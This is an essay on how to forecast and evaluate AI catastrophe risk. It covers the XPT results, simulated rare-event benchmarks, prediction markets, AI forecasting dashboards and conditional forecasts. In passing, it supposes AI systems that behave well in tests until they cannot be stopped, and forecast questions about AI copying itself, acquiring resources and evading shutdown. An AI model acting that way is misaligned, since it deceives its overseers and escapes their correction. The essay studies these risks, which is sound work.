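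There is plenty of data on cybercrime, but AI's contribution is hard to isolate. According to Jackson and colleagues, the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record AI's role even when other sources confirm it. They also say that as AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, investigators will find fewer attacks made without it and lose the baseline they need to measure its effect.

Reports required by law should be more complete than voluntary ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model that causes injury or death. California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so there is no official public count yet. The duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, so companies that look less carefully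 will have less to report. Jackson and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who report in good faith, and an independent body to receive reports. NASA runs a similar system for aviation because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator.

For biological misuse, experiments may be more informative than incidents, which are few and often secret. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI model and compare how they and people without access perform on a relevant task. Forecasters can predict the result, which arrives within months and doesn't require anyone to be harmed. But such a study tests only some of the steps in an attack, so success in a laboratory exercise doesn't show that someone could carry one out.

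### Five sample questions

A useful proxy question needs a threshold high enough to exclude everyday failures and a source that will record whether AI was involved. The examples below are about events in 2027.

| Subject | What would have to happen | Source for resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AI accident (smaller harm) | A single accident kills at least 50 people, and investigators name an AI system's error as a cause | Official accident investigation |
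| Cyberattack (smaller harm) | Attackers who used AI for most steps of an intrusion cut power to at least 100,000 customers for 24 hours | Report by a national cybersecurity agency |
| Biological misuse (precursor) | Prosecutors charge at least one person with trying to make a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help | Court filings |
| Stolen model (precursor) | Outsiders obtain the complete weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of a leading developer's most capable system | Developer's statement or court filing |
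| Loss of control (precursor) | A developer loses control of a model, which then injures or kills at least one person | California's summary of incident reports |

Investigations can take years, so the organisers should allow until the end of 2029 for the evidence to appear. Otherwise many events would count as "no" only because officials had not finished investigating. The organisers should also cancel the last question if California publishes only a total for all types of incident, since forecasters would be guessing how to interpret it.

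Asking the first three questions separately for ten countries would give 32 questions a year. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.02, these would be worth about 20 independent questions. The organisers would also have to check that forecasters gave most of them a probability of 5% or less, so that they count as rare-event questions.

The accident question is the easiest to resolve but probably the least connected to a global catastrophe. The theft of a model is more relevant, because thieves could remove its safeguards, but a developer may never discover the theft or may keep it quiet. Turning answers about such steps into a probability of catastrophe requires conditional forecasts. Skill at forecasting these proxies also may not carry over to forecasting the catastrophe itself.

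### Catastrophe without smaller versions

One objection to proxy questions is that an AI catastrophe might come without smaller versions first. People secretly preparing a biological attack have good reason to avoid a small one that would alert the police. An AI system with harmful goals might behave well until people could no longer stop it. Jackson and colleagues note the related concern that models may recognise when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weak evidence of safety.

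The LEAP experts' forecasts suggest that many of them expect a catastrophe to come about differently from smaller disasters. Their median forecasts are 62% for a smaller AI disaster by 2050 (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) and 2% for a catastrophe. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, that implies about one catastrophe for every 48 smaller events. A single power law for deaths would fit that ratio only with an exponent of 0.23, and a third of events that kill at least 50 people would then kill at least 5,000. That seems less likely than a separate route to catastrophe, though medians from two questions may not describe any one expert's view.

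Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island suffered core damage before Chernobyl, the industry's worst accident. But the NRC estimates that Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island, and the two reactors had very different designs. A smaller accident can also lead to changes that prevent a larger one. In that case the proxy has worked as a warning, but a forecaster who took it as a sign of a coming catastrophe will seem to have exaggerated.

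How much the objection matters depends on the share of catastrophes that would give a warning. Suppose someone starts with the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100, then watches several years for warnings and sees none. Even if warnings occurred only before catastrophes, about 88% of catastrophes would need to have given a warning by then for the estimate to fall to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If only half would have done so, the estimate falls to about 1.5%, and more years without warnings cannot reduce the risk from catastrophes that give no warning.

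A warning can still be strong evidence. Suppose half of catastrophes would produce a particular warning, as would 5% of cases that end safely. Seeing it would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 3% to about 24%, or to 35% if 88% of catastrophes would produce it. The possibility of a catastrophe without warning therefore weakens the case for acting on a warning much less than it weakens the case for feeling safe when none has occurred.

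## Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare events

Few forecasters have a long record on rare events, so people usually support a forecast of AI catastrophe with a record on other questions. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting elections, wars and economic figures, and benchmarks rank AI systems on similar questions. Relying on these records assumes that forecasters who do well on ordinary events also do well on rare and unprecedented ones.

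Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasting skill carries over between very different kinds of events. Someone who has called many elections correctly has probably learned how far to trust polls and how often incumbents win. That knowledge doesn't help them estimate the chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, because there are no relevant polls and no earlier landings to count. Hadshar also acknowledges limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or to long-range questions. But some habits of good forecasters, such as looking for a base rate or noticing when two of their own probabilities conflict, could help with almost any question.

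### A simple model of transfer

Suppose that each forecaster has one level of skill on ordinary questions and another on rare-event questions, that both follow a normal distribution, and that they have a correlation of *r* across forecasters. A client who has seen no record is uncertain about a forecaster's rare-event skill, with some variance σ². Learning the forecaster's ordinary skill exactly, which would take an endless record, reduces that variance to

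σ²(1 − *r*²)

so even an endless ordinary record removes only a share *r*² of it. Real records also contain luck. If two ordinary records of the same length would have a correlation of *R* with each other, one of them removes only *Rr*².

The same formula applies to bias, the factor by which a forecaster typically overstates or understates the probability of rare events. Suppose the client starts out 95% sure that this factor is less than ten in either direction.

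| Correlation *r* | Share of variance removed | Remaining 95% range, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | factor of 10 |
| 0.3 | 9% | factor of 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | factor of 7.3 |
| 0.76 | 58% | factor of 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 81% | factor of 2.7 |

*r* would have to be just above 0.95 to narrow the range to a factor of two. Rare-event questions are much more efficient because they test the bias directly. I calculate roughly that about 20 independent questions forecast at 1% would reduce the client's uncertainty as much as an endless record on ordinary questions with *r* at 0.5, and about 100 would match such a record with *r* at 0.76.

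Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because scoring those forecasts would require catastrophes. The available evidence comes from forecasters who answered both kinds of question in one tournament, and from simulated worlds with many rare events.

### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

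Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. The XPT's published risk estimates are also medians, so they may also be more accurate than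 individual forecasts, though a median cannot remove an error that most participants share.

The largest shared error was about AI. Both groups underestimated how fast it would improve, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
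| Observed score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Observed score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters considered the olympiad result a rare event, and it happened. That outcome favours the experts' probability by 3.7 to 1. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, well above the 20 to 1 standard for telling two forecasters apart. But all four depended on the general pace of AI progress. If either all of them or none of them were going to happen, they would count for little more than one question, and the ratio would be closer to 3 or 4 to 1. The institute also chose these four as surprises after the results were known.

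On the climate questions, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

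The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. They relate accuracy to the size of a person's risk estimates, and nobody yet knows how accurate those estimates are, so the correlations don't estimate *r*. But if accurate and inaccurate participants hold much the same range of views, their short-run scores give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 to the AI experts' 3%.

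A modest correlation between skill and risk estimates could still exist. With 169 participants, an estimated correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. Luck in the scores also pulls the estimate towards zero. If participants' scores on a second set of 38 questions would have a correlation of only 0.3 with their scores on the first, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.14.

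Thirty-eight questions are enough to show that the participants knew more than the public, because that difference is very large, and they can reveal a big shared mistake, such as the one about AI. They are too few to show whether anyone's 1% forecasts are calibrated. Even if every question had a true probability of 1%, the expected number of events would be 0.38, and seeing no events would support only an upper bound of about 7.6% on that probability. The questions also share causes. If the outcomes had an average correlation of 0.05, all 38 would provide about as much information as 13 independent questions.

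The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### Rare events in replayed worlds

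Simulations avoid the shortage of events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) test AI models on computer-generated worlds. They run a world to a chosen moment, save it, and give the models a report of its state and history. They then continue the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a flood follows in 15 of them, its probability is about 1.5%, and they can score a forecast against that figure instead of a single yes-or-no outcome.

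The rare-event test uses Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. Lee and colleagues took 15 cities, paused each at two dates and asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods, from three to ten game years ahead. That made 3,000 questions, including some about disasters. The event's true probability was above zero but no higher than 5% for 940 questions, and between 5% and 95% for 983.

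All 24 AI models overestimated the rare events. The average true probability was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, or 3 to 20 times too high. No model scored better than a constant forecast of 5%, although that forecast relied on knowing that no true probability in the set was higher. Sixteen models scored better than the base rate, the average probability of the same event in the other cities. More capable models, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks, tended to overestimate less (the rank correlation between capability and average forecast was −0.68).

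The models' rankings on ordinary and rare-event questions had a correlation of 0.76 in the city simulator but −0.70 in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-run civilisations compete. In FreeCiv, the models that did best on ordinary questions therefore tended to do worst on rare ones. This reversal came largely from the models' general tendency to give high or low probabilities. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on 300 rare events and badly on 750 ordinary ones. A record on ordinary questions can thus be a misleading guide to skill on rare events, even within one game.

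The correlation would probably be lower than 0.76 for AI catastrophes. The ordinary and rare questions concerned the same cities and appeared in the same prompts, whereas elections and AI catastrophes have little in common. The 24 models also differed greatly in ability, which tends to raise a correlation. If skill on ordinary questions varied only a third as much among the forecasters a client was choosing between, and nothing else changed, the correlation would fall from 0.76 to about 0.36.

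Some of the overestimation comes from how the researchers selected questions. Suppose the report contains nothing to distinguish events with a true probability of 1% from an equal number with 9%. The best forecast is then 5% for every event, which is perfectly calibrated. But if a tester keeps only the events with true probabilities of 5% or less, only the 1% events remain, and the forecaster appears to overestimate fivefold. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about their strategy game. Choosing questions by true probability avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because cases aren't selected by outcome, but it can still penalise a good forecaster who has limited information.

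The replays start from the complete saved world, but the models get only a written report summarizing it, so no forecaster could be sure of matching the true probabilities. Better forecasts were still possible in at least some cases. In the benchmark's epidemic simulator, a standard set of epidemic equations, using only the information in the report, forecast infections without a vaccine better than 17 of the 24 models. Selection and missing information affect every model in the city test, so they don't explain why some models' average forecasts were six times as high as others'. More capable models may have overestimated less because they made better use of the same report.

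A decision-maker who sees a forecast of 1% needs a slightly different test, one that measures how often events happen when the forecaster says 1%. The rare-event test selects events with low probability and checks what the forecaster said. The two tests can give opposite results. Among the ordinary FreeCiv questions, forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, but the true probabilities of those events averaged 43.6%. Lee and colleagues had removed events with probabilities of 5% or less from that set, so this figure exaggerates underestimation, just as the rare-event figure exaggerates overestimation. Neither figure gives a factor for correcting a model's forecast of catastrophe.

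Lee and colleagues also report that the size of the bias depends on details such as how many questions each prompt contained (50) and how much reasoning the models used (the lowest setting for most). A thousand replays are also too few for the smallest risks. An event with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never occurring in them, and it is then left out of the rare-event set.

The same models made the opposite error when they forecast quantities, such as a civilisation's population. Outcomes should have exceeded the models' 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but at the longest forecast range in FreeCiv they did so 55.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data on measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. So a model can give too much probability to a rare event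 named in a question, yet too little to very large outcomes. An AI catastrophe is both, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict.

### Markets and credit ratings

Prediction markets provide many forecasts of rare events, along with real outcomes. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents is roughly a forecast of 3%. In *Makers and Takers* (2025), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan examined more than 300,000 contract prices on Kalshi, an American exchange. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, so the events happened less than half as often as the prices implied. This test groups events by forecast, as a decision-maker would want, and also shows overestimation.

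However, low prices can be too high even when traders know the true odds. Some buyers enjoy a long shot and will overpay for it. Other traders may have little reason to correct the price, because selling a 2-cent contract means setting aside 98 cents to gain 2, a return of about 2%. If the contract runs for a year and the exchange pays no interest, a savings account may pay more. Many contracts also concern the same event, such as different ranges for tomorrow's temperature, so the effective number of questions is well below 300,000. Nearly all the contracts are about familiar matters with a long history.

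Credit ratings show that a good record on a familiar subject may not carry over to a new one. Rating agencies had decades of experience with corporate bonds, and companies with the top rating, AAA, hardly ever defaulted within five years. Before 2008 the agencies gave the same rating to collateralised debt obligations, securities that repackaged mortgages. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's put the chance that these AAA-rated securities would default within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% of them did, more than 200 times the forecast rate.

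The risk of the new securities depended on whether many borrowers would default together, which matters much less in rating a single company. If a security fails only when three mortgages all default, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting, the chance of failure is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent and 1 in 20 if they always default together. A record on corporate bonds is little evidence of which assumption is right. Lack of skill was not the only cause of the agencies' error, since the issuers paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a financial motive to be generous. Still, the error was in the opposite direction from the one in prediction markets, and the agencies made it on forecasts near 0.1%, which is where some people now put the risk from AI.

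### AI models as forecasters of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. It uses the four models that score highest on a general capability index, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the median of the four.

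The models' forecasts cover several horizons and many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, epidemics and misaligned AI, and some depend on how capable AI becomes. At launch, the median probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. The first two figures imply that the risk rises steeply, with the later years before 2031 averaging about 14 times the risk of the first.

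The forecasts behind a median of four models are not independent, because the models can all read the same published forecasts and were trained on much of the same text. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models, without web access, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models' answers probably reflect both what people have written and choices made in training, and that AI models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

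The forecasts from AIRO's models differ more than that. For 2050, the median is 6%, but Opus 5's forecast is 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's is 7.5%. Their records on ordinary questions could settle this fivefold difference only if those records were very informative about rare events.

### The appeal to parity with superforecasters

As a reason to trust such forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute cites an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. It says this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be state of the art, but notes that AIRO's forecasts are different.

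The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Across all questions, tests of whether the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests found no statistically significant difference, but this does not show that the accuracies are equal. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it says the statistical adjustment linking them to today's questions becomes less reliable with time.

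Good Judgment disputes the claim, though it has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise often, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also argues that many of the "market" questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, quotes a forecaster who is concerned that an AI system will eventually pass the human score by chance, because new systems enter every two weeks.

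The most serious objection is that an AI system can score well by copying a good market price, without any judgement of its own. ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price, and Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Copying would be useless for AI catastrophe, where there is no liquid market and the nearest substitute is other people's published guesses. Dominus's finding that no entrant was significantly better than the price, after correction for the number of tests, is consistent with copying. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) offers some evidence against it. It reports that on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, an AI system was slightly less accurate than the market, yet combining the two did better than the market alone. Combining them could not have helped if the system had merely copied the price.

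Good Judgment's comparisons are not conclusive either. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and it says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on them. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight of these decisions a year, so the test, which began in November 2024, had covered only about 13 by the end of April 2026. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten AI bots in every quarterly comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports four of these wins, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, three of them statistically significant. The paper also questions several earlier claims of parity because they tested models on questions that had already resolved, whose answers can leak into the test. The Metaculus comparisons used questions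 that had not yet resolved, so the near-tie between professionals and bots in summer 2026 is better evidence that AI systems have caught up on ordinary questions.

Even if AI systems fully matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, that would be little reason to trust AIRO's forecasts. The systems that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench are not AIRO's four models with AIRO's research tools. More importantly, a match would justify trusting AIRO on rare AI events only as much as we trust superforecasters on them, and the XPT results give little reason to do so. Superforecasters gave the four AI achievements that surprised them an average probability of 9.7%. The XPT superforecasters also put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, about an eighth of AIRO's 6%. Some of that gap may reflect what happened between 2022 and 2026, but it shows how much two groups with similar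 scores on ordinary questions can disagree about a rare event.

Rare-event questions could reveal which of AIRO's models is more accurate much sooner than ordinary questions would. If Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on other independent questions as widely as they do about 2050, the expected evidence would eventually reach 20 to 1 in favor of the more accurate model. That would take about 80 questions if the lower probabilities were right and about 50 if the higher ones were.

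## Conditional forecasts and chains of probabilities

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. It equals the chance that both events happen divided by the chance of the condition. For example, if there is a 10% chance that outsiders steal a leading AI model, and a 0.5% chance that they steal it and cause a catastrophe with it, then the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe is 5%. A theft is evidence about catastrophe only if someone can estimate this conditional probability. The LEAP experts' separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress were conditional forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks AIRO's models similar questions.

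### "If it happens" and "if we make it happen"

Decision-makers usually want to know what effect an action would have, but an ordinary conditional forecast doesn't isolate that effect. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of AI regulation. A new law might reduce the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for legislators to act.

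Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous and an 80% chance that it turns out to be fairly safe. Legislators have an 80% chance of passing a safety law if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is fairly safe. The law halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 10% to 5% if AI is dangerous and from 0.2% to 0.1% if it is fairly safe.

| | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
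|---|---|---|
| Legislators decide in response to events | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Someone imposes or blocks the law whatever happens | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The conditional forecasts, in the first row, are correct, and a long record would show that they were calibrated. But anyone who read them as the law's effects would conclude that it makes a catastrophe nearly five times as likely. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using prediction markets to choose policies, gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, so researchers need randomised trials to find out what the vitamin itself does.

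Forecasters can sometimes recover the effect by adding the common causes to the condition. In the example above, asking separately about dangerous and fairly safe AI is enough, since the law halves the risk in each case. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that AI systems could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause.

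### Most conditional questions never get a score

A tester can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition comes true one time in ten, the tester needs 3,000 questions to collect the 300 resolved cases required for a 1% ceiling. At 50 questions a year, that takes 60 years. Getting 300 cases for each of Alexander's 1,024 combinations would take about 307,000 questions, even if all the combinations were equally common.

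These counts assume that each question has its own independent condition. If all 3,000 questions depend on the same condition, such as rapid AI progress by 2030, there is a 90% chance that none can be scored. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites the UN climate panel's temperature forecasts for several air pollution scenarios. At most one scenario will come true, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others.

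Forecasters may also neglect questions whose conditions seem unlikely to occur. *Replication Markets* (2020) discusses this problem in markets where traders forecast whether scientific results would hold up if someone repeated the study, but there is money to repeat only a few studies. It proposes choosing those studies at random. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the organisers multiply the payoffs on the selected studies by 20, so traders have the same incentive to be accurate about every study.

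Random selection also removes the common causes that distort the safety law example. A government could use it for a small decision, such as which AI developers to inspect first, to test forecasts of the effects of inspection, but it could hardly choose at random whether to regulate AI at all.

### A chain of three steps

Forecasters can also break an unlikely event into steps and multiply the conditional probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that outsiders steal a leading AI model. If they do, there is a 10% chance that they use it to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and if they release one, a 5% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

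Each step is far more common than the sequence, so it takes fewer questions to estimate. To estimate a probability *p* to within half its value, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = (1.96/0.5)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*

independent resolved questions. The last column of the table shows how many cases the tester would need if each one had to start before the theft.

| Quantity | Probability | Resolved questions needed | Cases needed from the start |
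|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 20% | 61 | 61 |
| Release of a pathogen after a theft | 10% | 138 | about 690 |
| Death of a tenth of humanity after a release | 5% | 292 | about 14,600 |
| Whole sequence | 0.1% | about 15,350 | about 15,350 |

The three steps together take 491 questions, about a thirtieth of the number needed for the whole sequence. That comparison is a little too favourable, because when three estimates are each within half of their true values, their product can be further off. Getting the product to within half of its true value takes about three times as many questions for each step, or 1,475 in all, which is still only a tenth of the number needed for the whole sequence.

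However, almost all of this saving disappears if the tester has to follow cases from the beginning. Only 2% of cases reach the third step, so getting 292 resolved questions about that step requires following 14,600 cases. Breaking up the sequence saves questions only when the tester can find cases in which the earlier steps, or something similar, have already happened.

For AI catastrophe, that means testing forecasters on analogues. Nobody has released a pathogen designed with a stolen AI model, so a tester would have to score forecasts about natural epidemics, laboratory accidents or leaks of other software. The third step needs the most questions and probably has the poorest analogues, because a designed pathogen may spread very differently from others. A good record on the analogues would support the forecast only as far as forecasting skill carries over to AI catastrophe.

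Errors in the steps also multiply. If a forecaster overstates each of the three probabilities by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. With the numbers of questions in the table, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch each of these overstatements only about half the time. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each step is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, independently of the others, the product is off by a factor of 3.4 a quarter of the time and by 1.5 otherwise. But a forecaster who overstates the probability of one step may well overstate the others.

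Forecasters can also easily make the product too small. Each step's probability has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Forecasters who use each step's overall probability instead will miss any cause that makes several steps likely together. Rating agencies made this kind of mistake with mortgages that default at the same time. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the risks from other routes have to be added.

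People can reach opposite conclusions depending on which outcome they break into steps. In the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, some sceptics thought extinction unlikely because so many things would have to go wrong. Some of the concerned participants replied that survival also requires many things to go right. If humanity needs ten safeguards to hold, and each has a 98% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that at least one fails is 18%. Adding steps lowers the estimated risk when the chain leads to extinction and raises it when the chain leads to survival. Neither estimate is very trustworthy until someone has tested the individual probabilities.

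### Near-term events that would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to find near-term events that would change forecasts of AI catastrophe. Both used a measure called the value of information, which is how much a person expects their log score on the long-run question to improve once they learn whether the near-term event happened. The institute expresses this as a share of the improvement from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

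In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The probability-weighted average of these two estimates must equal her present 20%. Learning whether AI does this by 2030 is worth about 2% of the maximum to her, which was a high value for the people in the study.

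*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) began with interviews of 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewers asked them for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for plausible events that would change it, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already occurred. The researchers turned the replies into 75 precise questions and had eight superforecasters estimate how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of extinction.

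The most informative question, which scored 6.3% of the maximum on average, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away people's rights by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The most informative of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored only 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

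With only eight forecasters, the exact ranking is unreliable. The scores also come from the forecasters' own untested conditional forecasts, so they measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether the forecasters react as they predicted when questions begin to resolve in 2030.

In the adversarial collaboration, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI worked together on the same kind of question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate began at 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The next table gives the median forecasts for some of these events. In the table, "alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals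 that people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| XPT superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
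| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Demonstrations of dangerous abilities or actual harm would change the sceptics' estimates most, raising them about tenfold. Progress on alignment would hardly affect the sceptics but would greatly reassure the concerned group. Each group would also change its mind if the people it trusted did. Several popular topics, including faster economic growth and mandatory testing of AI models, made no difference to the median member of either group.

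The sceptics could not have expected to change their estimates much. Someone who starts at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to seeing news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would exceed 0.1%.

The question expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities. For a typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The concerned participant in this pair, given the pseudonym Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. That estimate would rise to 30.5% if testers found the abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake, the sceptic, would stay close to 0.2% either way. The two would therefore move closer together mainly if testers didn't find the abilities and Yael became less worried.

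The answer would still help compare the two groups' records. The concerned group's median probability that testers would find these abilities was 25 times the sceptics', so finding them would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1. If 2030 passes without such a finding, that will favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.3 to 1. Neither result would be direct evidence about the later steps from dangerous abilities to catastrophe, which account for most of the disagreement.

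The participants' conditional forecasts were also unstable. On a version of the question about increasingly deadly AI events they answered in about ten minutes, the concerned group's median risk if the events happened was 37%, compared with their original 25%. On a version they studied for about an hour, it was 17%. Rosenberg and colleagues add that participants could read the questions as being about an event's effect or about everything its occurrence would reveal, and that most seem to have chosen the second reading. So the table can't show which events would themselves make the world safer.

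### Conditional forecasts in simulated worlds

Replays of a simulated world can provide the missing cases. Lee and colleagues used the strategy game FreeCiv to test conditional forecasts. After a model gave a probability for an event, they told it one true fact about what happened later in the game and asked again. The correct answer to the second question was how often the event happened in replays where that fact was true.

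When the fact and the event were clearly related, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. However, the changes were often much too large or too small, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. The mean squared gap between the new forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for a baseline that ignored the fact and gave the frequency of the event in other games. None of the 24 models beat this baseline.

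Most of this error probably came from the starting forecasts. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact was revealed, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. A model that starts with a poor estimate can react sensibly to new information and still end with a poor one. The same could happen to someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe conditional on a warning event without first having a sound estimate of the risk.

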